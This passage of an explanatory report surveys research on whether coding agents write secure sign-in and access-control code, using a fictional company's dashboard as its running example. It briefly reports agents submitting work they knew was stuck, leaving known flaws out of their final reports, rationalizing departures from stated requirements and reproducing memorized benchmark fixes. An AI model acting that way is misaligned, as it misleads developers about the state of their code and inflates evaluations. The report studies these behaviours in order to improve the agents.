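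The increase in the joint score, which Farinha had chosen in advance as the main measure, was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.109). Eight tasks improved and two got worse. Only programs that passed the functional tests could count toward the joint score, so it couldn't exceed 20. Eighteen of those 20 programs were secure, compared with 12 of 25 without the requirements.

Farinha also ran 28 BaxBench applications in three settings. In one, a separate agent retrieved the requirements and added them to the prompt, and Opus 4.5 then wrote each application in a single response. In the other two, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 retrieved the requirements itself and wrote the applications, once in FastAPI and once in Flask, another Python framework. Each cell below gives the number of secure, working applications out of all working applications.

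| Setting | No reminder | Retrieved requirements | Tested weaknesses named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single response, FastAPI | 17 of 26 (65%) | 18 of 21 (86%) | 23 of 27 (85%) |
| Agent, FastAPI | 16 of 23 (70%) | 15 of 18 (83%) | 20 of 22 (91%) |
| Agent, Flask | 18 of 24 (75%) | 16 of 19 (84%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |

The rise from 65% to 86% came mostly from a drop in the number of working applications, from 26 to 21. The number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18. With either agent setting, the requirements slightly reduced this number. None of the changes in this number was statistically significant.

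The requirements may still have prevented attacks. Among the 17 applications that the benchmark could fully assess in both versions of the single-response test, four were insecure without the requirements but secure with them, and none showed the reverse. That difference could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.125). With 28 applications, the test had only about a 14% chance of detecting a 12.5-point improvement in the joint score.

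Farinha emphasises that working applications were about as secure with the retrieved requirements as with the prompt that named the tested weaknesses. But these experiments didn't include BaxBench's general security reminder. In the published results, that reminder alone raised the secure share of working programs from 65% to 78%, so some of Farinha's gain may come from drawing attention to security. The experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from selecting the right requirements.

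### Reasons for caution about the security gain

Farinha designed the manual, the collection of requirements, and the server. Other people can inspect all three in the published files, and Farinha finalized the collection before using either benchmark. However, experts haven't reviewed the collection, and Farinha alone judged why the programs failed.

Farinha fixed the instructions for using the server later, after revising them during a day of trial runs on DualGauge tasks. The trials included 33 of the 59 tasks in the final experiment. This may have made the requirements look more effective, even though the instructions contained no answers. The experiment also had only one program per task in each condition, so it couldn't measure how much results vary between attempts.

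DualGauge's software for running the programs also had a defect, which at first kept 22 of the 59 programs written with requirements from starting. Before Farinha repaired it, only 11 passed both sets of tests, one fewer than without the requirements. The repair hardly changed the security result, but the apparent improvement in passing both sets of tests depended on it.

The language model that judged security also made mistakes. It passed two programs on every security test even though their code had not run. In the Fibonacci example, it passed both versions, including one that ran for 60 seconds before the testing software stopped it. BaxBench provides more direct evidence because it ran real attacks, but its sample was smaller.

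### When stricter code breaks the application

In the single-response BaxBench test, six applications worked without the written security requirements but failed with them. Two contained coding errors, including a call to a library that wasn't installed. The other four enforced rules that the functional tests weren't designed for. One wouldn't start because the benchmark's secret was only 11 characters long, and another rejected requests with no declared content type.

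In the login application, such a rule also kept BaxBench from fully assessing security. The specification listed an email address and a password as the login fields, but the test also sent the user's name. Code written with the requirements rejected unknown fields, so a valid user couldn't sign in. One of the security tests needed the same login, so it couldn't finish.

DualGauge had similar conflicts. Of the 23 tasks that newly passed all security tests, 17 failed at least one functional test. Farinha attributes seven of those failures to code that enforced an unexpected security requirement, four to tests that demanded unstated details, four to the testing environment, and two to errors by the model.

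Some of these failures reflect badly written tests, but a real application could have the same problem. If an older version of Larkfield's phone app sends an extra field, a dashboard that rejects unknown fields will lock out that version's users. An agent needs to know what existing software sends before it can safely tighten the rules.

Farinha reran the agent-written applications with longer passwords, longer secrets and valid card numbers. In this rerun, 20 FastAPI applications worked and were secure when the agent had been given the security requirements, compared with 17 when it hadn't. For Flask, the number was 19 either way. Farinha chose these changes after seeing the original failures, so the rerun helps explain the original results but doesn't replace them.

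The benchmarks also did not count some added protections. Sixteen of the 28 single-response programs written with requirements included limits on requests or resource use, and five included account lockouts after failed logins. None of the programs written with the other two prompts included either control. Farinha searched the code for these controls but did not test them, so some may not work.

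A list of requirements can't help with a weakness it leaves out. In one application, the server returned 41 requirements, but none covered search patterns that take a very long time to process, and the program failed the test for that attack. The program passed with the prompt that named this weakness.

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to reduce the conflict between security and function. The system first creates tests for both, which the coding agent can't see while it writes. It prompts the agent to consider the retrieved weaknesses without changing required behaviour, then uses failed tests to guide repairs. In the worked example, the agent received this guidance, but its first program still had a logging flaw, which the tests exposed.

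### Two opposite results from repeated revision

Repeated revision made code less secure in one experiment and more secure in another, though the experiments differed in several ways. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) reported 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds of revision. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (Datta, Aljohani and Do, 2025), the share of secure programs rose from 70.7% to 79.4% after three rounds.

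| | Shukla and colleagues | Datta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o | Five openly available coding models |
| Starting code | 10 programs with no known vulnerabilities | The models' own answers to 1,404 tasks, about 29% insecure |
| Request in each round | Improve speed, features, security or the code in general | Fix the weaknesses that a scanner has found |
| Feedback on specific flaws | None | Type of weakness and a short hint |
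| Final check | Several scanners and manual review | The scanner that provided the feedback |

The starting code alone could explain part of the difference. A program with no known vulnerabilities can only stay the same or get worse by the researchers' count. In Datta and colleagues' experiment, more than a quarter of the answers needed repair.

The requests also gave the models different goals. Shukla and colleagues found 158 vulnerabilities over the whole experiment when they asked for new features and 38 when they asked for better security. In one example, GPT-4o started with a secure function that validated login tokens, and by the tenth round it had added a complex multi-factor login with errors in its fallback path.

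Even the security requests didn't identify a flaw to fix. GPT-4o sometimes replaced standard encryption functions with its own or added layers of protection that didn't work together. Only 27% of the rounds with security requests produced a net improvement. In the other experiment, each model received the scanner's findings, and most of the gain (6.0 of 8.7 percentage points) came in the first round.

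Both headline figures are hard to interpret. Shukla and colleagues' programs started with no known vulnerabilities, so the 37.6% increase can't be relative to the original code, and they don't say which round they used for comparison. Datta and colleagues used the same scanner to guide and grade the repairs, so a model could get credit for removing the pattern that triggered a warning without removing the weakness. They also didn't test whether the revised programs still did what the task required.

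In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had models revise 24 short programs for ten rounds. For three newer models, 4.2% to 10.5% of the revision sequences ended with more scanner-detectable flaws of critical or high severity.

The researchers then tried rejecting any revision by GPT-5 Nano that added such a flaw. This kept the scanner's count from rising, but another model reviewed the finished code and found more hidden security flaws in 20.8% of the sequences, up from 12.5% without the scanner. In one case, a request for an administrator shortcut led to code that bypassed the permission checks, and the scanner didn't detect it.

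Chen and colleagues reduced the figure to 2.1% with a system that identifies important security code and rejects revisions that remove or weaken it. They tested their own system on small programs, and the model that reviewed the programs may have made mistakes. Still, the result suggests that specific written rules are more useful when something enforces them during later changes.

Singh and colleagues' self-audit is more specific than a vague request for improvement but less specific than feedback on a known flaw. The assistant has a list of rules but has to find which ones its code is missing. At Larkfield, an agent asked to "improve the login code" has no reason to preserve the audience check. If it is asked to confirm that the server rejects the shoe shop's token, it knows what to look for, and a test can then check its answer.

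### The rules Larkfield can copy from a standard

Written standards for OAuth and OpenID Connect already exist, both in the protocol documents and in chapter V10 of OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard. The chapter recommends using an established authorization server with a secure configuration, and its requirements apply in addition to the general ones for web applications. Some of them depend on whether the application can keep a client secret, so an agent has to know the application's design before it can select the right rules.

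For Larkfield's dashboard, a short instruction file might contain the following requirements.

```
1. Accept an ID token only if its signature, issuer, audience
   and expiry are valid.
2. Send a nonce and check that the ID token returns it.
   Protect the sign-in exchange against forged replies.
3. Find user accounts by issuer and subject, never by email.
4. Admit only: [Larkfield must decide].
5. Check the session and role on every protected route and
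   connection: [find these in the existing code].
```

The first three requirements are protocol rules, which a standard can supply almost completely. None of these experiments tested whether agents follow such rules for "Sign in with Google", but the results for session timeouts and login limits give some reason to expect an improvement.

The fourth is a policy rule, which only Larkfield can supply. Until it does, a standard can require the agent to refuse everyone access, which would at least make the missing decision obvious when Ana tries to sign in. Once Larkfield has decided, a developer can add the rule to the file so the agent won't have to infer it for the next task.

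The last is a project rule. A standard can require a check on every protected route, but the team has to either document Larkfield's own routes and session function and keep that file up to date, or leave the agent to find them in the code.

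## Asking the user for the access rules

The fourth line of Larkfield's instruction file is still blank, and it can't be filled in from a manual because the answer depends on whom Larkfield wants to admit. The rule has to come from someone at Larkfield or from a document where Larkfield has already recorded it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes some context as "locked in a human's head", where no model can infer it from the files.

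An agent should still search the project before asking, because a question wastes the developer's time if the access rules are already in the code or documents.

### From a missing decision to a working check

Software engineers call the work of finding out what a system must do requirement elicitation. For an access rule, it has five steps.

1. **Notice that a decision is missing.** Two reasonable answers would let different people in, and neither the standard nor the project settles which is right.
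2. **Ask a question the user can answer.** "Should the server compare the hd claim?" requires knowledge of Google's tokens. "Should people outside Larkfield be able to sign in?" does not.
3. **Record the answer.** The agent writes it in a project file, where the next task's agent will find it.
4. **Turn it into a check.** The agent writes code that enforces the answer on the server.
5. **Confirm it.** The agent describes the result in terms of people, and the developer approves or corrects it.

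For the staff dashboard, the exchange might run as follows.

| Agent's question | Developer's answer | Resulting check |
|---|---|---|
| Should people outside Larkfield be able to sign in? | No, except two contractors | The hosted domain must equal larkfield.example, or the account must be on an invitation list |
| How long do the contractors need access? | Until the end of March | Each invitation has an expiry date |
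| Does a new employee get in at once? | Yes, but not to payroll | A new account starts with a role that can't open payroll pages |
| Who may open the payroll pages? | The payroll clerks | Every payroll route requires the clerk role |

The agent could then confirm that Ana gets in, that Ben and Carla don't, that the contractors lose access in April, and that a driver can't open the payroll. A developer can judge those statements without reading the code.

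Explaining the questions can help people without security training to answer them. *The EVerest Dataset for Secure Software Engineering* (2026) describes a questionnaire about security requirements, sent to the community of EVerest, an open-source project for electric-vehicle charging. The questionnaire gave a definition, some prompts and an example for each of four security objectives. Seven people submitted 67 requirements, and the researchers kept 57, including ten on authentication. The researchers did not compare this questionnaire with a plainer one, so the result shows only that the method can work.

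For the fourth step, *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a system that splits a plain-language rule into a decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose before it writes any policy code. Larkfield's last answer would become "allow", "payroll clerk", "open", "payroll pages". Splitting a rule this way also exposes gaps. For example, "staff can use the orders page" doesn't specify whether staff may change orders or only read them. The system checks its output with tests, but it can still produce different policies from the same sentence on different runs.

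The confirmation step matters because a generated rule can be slightly too broad. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a request to let developers read project files. A model might let them read everything whose name starts with "project-", when the owner meant only the folder "project-data".

### How often agents ask

Much of the recent research builds on *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). It used GPT-4o to shorten the descriptions of 500 well-described problems from open-source projects, removing important details. The agent received either the full or the shortened description and could question a simulated user who knew the full one. Without an explicit instruction to interact, the models almost never asked anything.

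The researchers then varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. In the neutral prompt, they told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, and in the strong one, that questions were critical to success.

| Model | Neutral: didn't ask when it should have | Neutral: asked needlessly | Strong: didn't ask when it should have | Strong: asked needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
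| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only the two Sonnet models distinguished complete from incomplete requests reasonably well, and each did best with a different prompt. Llama asked about nearly everything when strongly encouraged to ask, while Qwen never asked. The shortened descriptions were vaguer than most real ones, which should have made the gaps easier to notice.

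These models are old now, but newer ones have the same difficulty. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of the necessary questions a model asks (recall) and what share of its questions are necessary (precision). With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the necessary questions, Grok 4.5 asked 16% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%. GPT-5.5's main problem was that it asked too few questions, since 59% of those it did ask were necessary.

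In HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in database queries. On the software tasks, four models asked for clarification on 24% to 36% of these gaps. They solved 67% to 85% of these software tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the information, but 1% to 9% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask.

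The scoring exaggerates this drop because an agent had to fill every gap to pass. An agent that found each of four gaps a third of the time would find all four in about 1% of attempts (0.33⁴ ≈ 0.012). But access rules deserve similarly strict scoring. If Larkfield's agent asks about contractors but forgets payroll, the drivers can still read everyone's salary.

Even an agent that notices missing information may not ask about it. In 45% of the cases where Claude Opus 4.6 failed to stay aligned with the task, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. When Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with rewards for well-aimed questions, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training it only on database queries also improved its questions on software tasks.

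### How much the answers improve the result

When agents do ask, the answers help a great deal. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also ran a version in which the prompt required agents to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 reached 54% of its own.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on larger projects. Its 100 tasks were built from real freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent questioned a simulated client, then wrote the software without further help. The researchers compared three conditions for two models.

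| Share of tasks that passed every test | No answers | After questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% after asking its questions. The agents' instructions required them to clarify critical details, so these figures don't show what happens when nobody tells an agent to ask.

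Even so, the agents stopped asking too early. On average, they got complete answers about only 34% to 54% of the requirements that were hidden at the start, depending on the model. The simulated client answered what the agent asked and volunteered little else. A real client might do the same, so an agent that doesn't bring up contractors may never learn about them.

Questions work best before the agent starts coding. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate was 49% when it asked first and 26% when it could keep asking while it coded. GLM-5.3 Flash's rates were 39% and 13%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that an answer about the goal loses nearly all its value once an agent has done 10% of the work, while answers about inputs stay useful until about halfway through. After that, asking any kind of question gave worse results than never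 asking.

But an agent can also ask too early, before it knows what is missing. In HiL-Bench's database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. The agent at Larkfield should therefore read the dashboard's code first, find the payroll pages, and ask who may open them before it writes the sign-in.

### Question tools and planning modes

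Coding tools already give agents a way to ask the user questions. According to Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, Claude may interrupt its work to get permission to use a tool, for example to delete files, or to ask a clarifying question, such as which database a new project should use. It asks clarifying questions by calling AskUserQuestion, a function that shows the user multiple-choice options. Anthropic says these questions are especially common in plan mode, where Claude explores the project before changing it.

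An agent's requests for permission to edit files can give the user a false sense of control. Larkfield's developer might approve every edit without deciding who may access the dashboard.

Developers can also offer this kind of question in agents that use models from companies other than Anthropic. Spring (2026), which makes a widely used Java framework, documents its own version of AskUserQuestion that works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

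Planning alone doesn't supply a missing rule. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks with incomplete instructions and had them write a plan before carrying it out. Planning first didn't raise the share of tasks that met every requirement on the first submission for any of the three models, and Kimi K3's share fell from 21.9% to 17.2%. The agents often stopped exploring too soon and then faithfully carried out an incomplete plan. The researchers built this simple planning mode themselves, so commercial ones may do better.

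Some developers keep a written specification instead. The blog post *what is plan mode* (2025) describes one way to do this. Its author avoided Claude Code's plan mode because it kept requesting approval. He or she has the agent ask clarifying questions, works through them in a text editor, and turns the result into a file the agent can use for the job. At Larkfield, such a file would also preserve the decision about contractors after the conversation ends.

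### Functional details and access rules

Almost all of this evidence concerns what a program should do rather than who may use it. *ClarEval* (2026), for example, makes requests unclear by removing details from short programming exercises. HiL-Bench has at least one case about access, in which two sources conflict on whether administrators have a special privilege, but Trinh and colleagues don't report such cases separately.

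*AM-Bench* (2026) comes closer. One of its conditions leaves restrictions or authorization requirements unstated, and its examples include a task about directory permissions. The condition also covers which actions are permitted and what must stay unchanged, so even a score for the whole condition wouldn't isolate access rules. No public study seems to have measured how often coding agents ask who may sign in.

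Agents may ask about access less often than about function, because a missing functional detail can stop the work, while sign-in runs without a domain restriction. *Ambig-DS* (2026) found a similar pattern in data analysis. When its prompt discouraged unnecessary questions, models often chose a default without telling anyone, especially if the task could still run without the missing information. However, the word "staff" gives the agent a clue that many of the *Ambig-DS* tasks lack.

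It is also unclear whether asking questions makes code more secure. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) describes an assistant trained to ask for clarification. It reports one anecdote in which a question may have led to better error handling, and leaves the rest to further study.

### When the user can't answer

An agent can ask the right question and still get a bad answer. The simulated users in Ambig-SWE, HiL-Bench and SWE-Clar had the complete requirements, but Larkfield's developer may never have thought about former employees and may not have the authority to decide who can see the payroll.

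Liu and colleagues studied users who don't know everything their project needs. In 100 recorded sessions between people and coding agents, they found that 56% of the opening instructions left out something the project turned out to need. For 52% of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have inferred the missing information from the project. The researchers also built 64 tasks in which a simulated user understands only part of the problem. In one, a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the owner asks for automatic retries. The owner doesn't realise that most of the timed-out payments went through, so an agent that follows the request charges customers twice.

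Asking the owner whether each order should be charged once would help, but the agent has to read the payment records to know that the question matters. Eight leading models met every requirement on the first submission in 61% to 83% of tasks with full instructions, and in 3% to 28% with partial instructions. In a quarter of 100 failed attempts, the agent invented its own rule even though the project documented a different one.

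This is a good argument against asking the user everything, but a weaker one against asking about policy. An agent shouldn't ask Larkfield's developer whether to check the audience, because the standard already specifies the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek wasted questions on technical details that users couldn't be expected to know, while the Claude models asked about behaviour. Anyone at Larkfield can understand a policy question such as "can someone who has left the company still get in?", even if they have to ask a manager for the answer.

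The developer can also ask first. In the study by Bappy and colleagues, one of the two developers who caught an unstated problem did so by asking the assistant whether any security concerns remained. The assistant mentioned a type of attack that the developer hadn't considered.

However, asking questions shouldn't become another way for agents to leave security to the user. A user who clicks "allow all users" because it is the first option has given little thought to who should have access.

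### Too many questions

People who receive a lot of pointless questions will probably stop reading them. ClarifyGPT, an older method that Fang and colleagues tested with GPT-5-mini, asked more of the necessary questions than an ordinary prompt, but only 14% of its questions were necessary. *Curiosity by Design* treats needless questions as a minor problem, but its evaluation also used a model to answer them, so it didn't test whether people would tire of them.

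Fang and colleagues' own method, CONTRA, keeps a question only if the answer would change what the program does. For each candidate question, it imagines two plausible answers, A and B, has the model write three programs for each, and runs all six on the same inputs. It counts an output as stable if at least two of the three programs agree on it. The question *q* passes if the stable outputs differ for some input *x*:

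Diff(*q*) = 1 ⇔ there is an *x* with *o*_A(*x*) ≠ *o*_B(*x*)

Suppose the question is whether people outside Larkfield may enter. Both sets of programs admit Ana, but only one set admits Carla, so only Carla's token reveals the difference. If the test inputs include only Larkfield employees, the method will discard this question, which is the most important one about the dashboard.

CONTRA doubled the average share of necessary questions that four models asked, from 19% with an ordinary prompt to 38%. It raised their average precision only slightly, from 42% to 45%, so more than half the questions they asked were still unnecessary by the benchmark's count. The tasks were small enough to run six versions of each program, which would take a lot of computation for a whole dashboard.

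### Restrictive defaults with a stated assumption

An agent could instead choose the safer answer itself and tell the developer. At Larkfield, it would build a login that admits only accounts whose hosted domain is larkfield.example, and finish with a message such as "I assumed that only Larkfield accounts may sign in. Contractors with other addresses can't enter until you add them." If it couldn't find out the company's domain, it would make the login refuse everyone.

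A simple calculation shows the appeal of this approach. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's default is wrong, *L* the resulting loss, and *c* the cost of interrupting the developer. A question is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *c*

With an open default, *L* could be the exposure of everyone's salary, possibly for months, whereas with a restrictive one it is more likely to be an hour of work lost by a contractor, who then reports the problem. The restrictive default therefore makes fewer questions worth asking. It is a bad fit for the shoe shop, which wants strangers to sign in, but the owner would discover the mistake with the first customer.

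Agents seldom mention flaws in their final reports, and a direct request for disclosure may not be enough. In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) studied cases in which an agent rationalizes ignoring a stated requirement. Before the agent wrote any code, they asked it to report where it had decided to depart from the task, and then to reconsider. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 43.4% of 113 tasks both with no intervention and when asked directly, but 49.6% when cast as an adviser to the people who had written the task and might revise it.

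That difference is seven tasks in a single run, and it concerns requirements that the task did state. It still suggests a better prompt for Larkfield than "list any security problems". The developer could ask the agent which access decisions the owner should review, so the agent can report an assumption without calling it a mistake.

No study appears to have compared asking the user for access rules with applying a restrictive default, but an agent can do both. If the developer is present, it can ask who should have access before it writes the code, and keep outsiders out until it has an answer. If the agent is working overnight, it can apply the restrictive default and state its assumption at the top of the report. It should also record the assumption in the project file, because if a locked-out contractor complains, the next agent may otherwise remove the domain check to fix the error.

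## Finding missing checks with tests, benchmarks and reviews

Larkfield can write down that only its own accounts may enter, but someone still has to check that the dashboard refuses everyone else. Ordinary tests don't check this because they use accounts that are allowed to do what is being tested, so they pass with or without an access check.

### Tests that expect refusal

A test can reveal a missing check only if it sends a request the dashboard should refuse and fails when the dashboard accepts it. Larkfield could start with these cases.

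| Test | Expected result | Rule it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana signs in with a token for the dashboard | Enters | Permitted users can get in |
| Ana's token for the shoe shop reaches the dashboard | Refused | Audience check |
| Carla signs in with her Northquay account | Refused | Domain restriction |
| Ben signs in with his personal account and old Larkfield address | Refused | Comparison of the hosted domain, not the email address |
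| A driver opens the payroll | Refused | Role check |
| A visitor without a session tries each protected route and connection | Refused | Session check |

The test with Ana's own token is still necessary, because a dashboard that turned everyone away would pass all the others.

A refusal test can also pass for the wrong reason. The shoe shop's token has the wrong audience and the wrong nonce, so a dashboard with no audience check might still refuse it because of the nonce. The test token should therefore be correct except for its audience. To check the test, the team can remove the audience check from a copy of the code and confirm that the test then fails.

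Someone also has to think of these cases. An agent that wrote login code without accounting for outsiders may also write tests that don't cover them. Larkfield's developer can add Carla to the list without reading the code, but has to know that people like her should be kept out.

### Features that developers once got wrong

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured coding agents with both kinds of test. Its benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks, each built from a real security repair in one of 100 open-source Python projects.

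1. They found a commit in which developers had fixed a vulnerability and added tests for it.
2. They went back to the version just before the fix and had an agent delete the faulty feature.
3. Another agent wrote a request for the missing feature without mentioning security.
4. The coding agent under test wrote the feature.
5. The researchers ran the project's functional tests and the security tests that came with the original fix.

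SusVibes includes a task only if the old, vulnerable version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the repaired version passed both. The functional tests therefore miss the original flaw in every task. SusVibes shows how often agents leave in a security flaw when functional tests don't detect it, but it can't be used to estimate how often functional tests miss security flaws in general.

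The researchers tried three agent programs with four models each. SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, produced the most working code when it used Claude 4 Sonnet. It solved 57.0% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure. The same agent had the highest security score, 12.9%, with Gemini 3 Pro.

All of these agents had received a general reminder to follow security practices. Zhao and colleagues then gave SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet two more specific kinds of help. The last column is calculated from the other two.

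| Guidance | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Agent first picks the likely weaknesses from a list | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Prompt names the actual type of weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

Letting the agent choose the weaknesses increased the number of secure solutions by five but reduced the number of working ones by 13. Naming the actual weakness increased the number of secure solutions by six and reduced the number of working ones by three. Gains this small could partly be chance, because the scores count one attempt per task.

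The agent also had trouble predicting which types of weakness a task could have. It picked about seven per task, while most tasks had only one. Even when its solution turned out secure, its choices covered only two-thirds of the actual weaknesses.

Tasks that involved several files were much harder. Given the general reminder, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced secure, working code for 15.4% of the tasks whose reference solution changed a single file, but for only one of the 23 tasks that involved two files and one of the 33 that involved more. This suggests that agents may struggle with access rules, which are often spread across many files.

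SusVibes covers authorization and sign-in but doesn't measure either separately. Its projects include authentik, an identity provider, and oauthenticator, which adds OAuth sign-in to shared data-science notebooks. Its list of weaknesses includes incorrect authorization but not the standard category for missing authorization. The broader category, broken access control, also includes unsafe file paths and open redirects, so a score for it wouldn't show how often agents omit a permission check.

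The library aiohttp-session stores data about signed-in users and lets an application set a maximum age for their sessions. In one published example, SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote code that read this limit and the session's start time but never used them to check whether the session had expired. Users could sign in normally, but a session cookie copied months earlier would still work. If Larkfield's dashboard had this flaw, a cookie on Ben's old laptop might still open it.

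### Newer models and other benchmarks

Scores on these tasks have risen since the original study. Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, tests new models on SusVibes tasks and publishes the results as the Agent Security League. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* reports a security score of 6.1% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 in February 2026, and 24.0% for Cursor with GPT-5.5, which led in April. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives the September scores.

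| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 43.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% |
| Claude Code with Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32.4% |

Of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions, 67 were secure. Haynes, who writes for Endor Labs, compares merging code because its tests pass to flipping a coin. That comparison holds only for tasks like these, where the researchers already knew that a developer had once made a security mistake that the functional tests hadn't caught. Most changes to a dashboard carry less risk.

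The fixes are also public, so a model may remember one from training instead of working it out. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports scores with and without the solutions that Endor Labs attributes to memory or copying. Removing those solutions lowered Opus 5's security score from 46.4% to 32.4% and Fable 5.1's from 41.3% to 37.4%, which put Fable 5.1 ahead of Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra's score did not change because Endor Labs confirmed no such cases for it.

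Small differences in the league therefore mean little. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) gives Fable 5.1 a score of 36.9%, about one task lower than in the table. In June, Compagna (2026) also corrected some first results, including those for Claude Opus 4.8, because memorized fixes and scoring problems had inflated them. The agent software can matter as much as the model. Endor Labs measured 29% for Fable 5 in Cursor but 19.6% in Claude Code.

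The league covers the same mix of weaknesses as SusVibes, and its overall scores don't separate authorization or sign-in from the rest. But one of its tasks involves a missing access check. Home Assistant, a program that controls smart homes, once served its error log as a static file without checking for a login. Anyone on the same network could read the log, which could contain sensitive data.

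Fable 5.1 was the only model in the league to rebuild this feature securely. Before changing anything, it read the code that checks logins and the code that delivers static files, and noted that "static paths bypass the view auth check". Nobody had stated this project rule, and the agent found it by reading code outside the feature it had to write.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) object in *SecureVibeBench* that SusVibes starts from the version just before a repair, although the developers may have introduced the flaw years earlier in quite different code. They traced 105 vulnerabilities to the commits that introduced them, so that an agent faces the same task as the developer who made the mistake. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct and secure code for 23.8% of the tasks. All the tasks involve memory errors in C and C++, so the benchmark doesn't cover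 authorization or sign-in.

### Reviews by another agent

A team can also have a second agent review what the first one wrote. Bai and colleagues' study of silent failures included four systems that divide work between agents with different roles, and these accounted for 115 of the 170 confirmed cases. In 87 of them, the flaw began in the plan or the design and a reviewing agent missed it.

In one case, a planning agent split a task into reading a file and formatting the response. The plan didn't mention that users should be able to read files from only one folder. A second agent wrote code that followed the plan. The reviewer had the same incomplete plan and approved the code after checking that it worked.

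These numbers don't show how often reviewers miss a flaw, because Bai and colleagues examined only failures that remained at the end, which excludes any flaw a reviewer caught. Only nine of the 170 cases were in authentication code. All the agents ran on the outdated GPT-4o-mini, and a reviewer that uses the same model as the programmer may overlook the same things.

*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four methods find missing permission checks, using 30 access-control flaws that developers of open-source web applications had disclosed since 2025. Two of the methods were CodeQL and Semgrep, static analyzers that search source code for known patterns without running it. The other two used the same openly available model, MiniMax-2.5.

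| Method | Flaws found, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0 |
| Semgrep | 0 |
| Agent told to audit the whole application | 3 |
| ABSENTIA, which has agents audit one route at a time | 19 |

Semgrep reported 6,398 problems in the vulnerable versions, but none matched the known flaws. The undirected agent had up to 200 steps for each application and used an average of 59. In 24 of the 30 runs, it stopped because it judged the audit complete.

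ABSENTIA first lists the application's routes, typically about 220. For each route, an agent writes down what the route should guarantee, looks for the code that enforces this, and tries to describe a request that would break the guarantee. For Larkfield's order page, the guarantee might be that customers can see only their own orders. The undirected agent used the same model, so ABSENTIA's better results came mainly from this procedure.

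ABSENTIA still missed 11 flaws. It had not listed the route in three cases and misjudged the code in the other eight. Of the 19 flaws it found, it reported two again after the developers had fixed them, which leaves 17 reliable detections. A stronger model confirmed only 51% of its findings, so a person has to check each one before anyone changes the code.

Results also vary between runs. On eight of the smaller applications, a single audit found 68% of the known flaws on average. Five audits together found 75%, but only 50% turned up in all five.

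### Checks that only look right

A model can also accept a permission check that has no effect. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, list four conditions that a check on a stored record has to meet:

- it concerns the user who is actually signed in;
- it concerns the record that the request will open or change;
- it stops the request if it fails;
- it is strict enough for the operation, so permission to read a record doesn't allow someone to change it.

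Suppose Larkfield's order page checks that a customer owns their own profile, then shows whichever order they asked for. Every customer passes this ownership check because it checks the profile instead of the order. A reviewer who looks only at whether there is a check will approve the page.

The researchers' tool, FLINT, deals with this by accepting some of a model's findings and verifying others. If the model identifies access to a record that needs protection, FLINT accepts the finding. If the model identifies a check that already protects the record, a separate program traces where the compared values come from and checks whether the comparison runs before the code opens the record. FLINT counts only the checks that pass this analysis.

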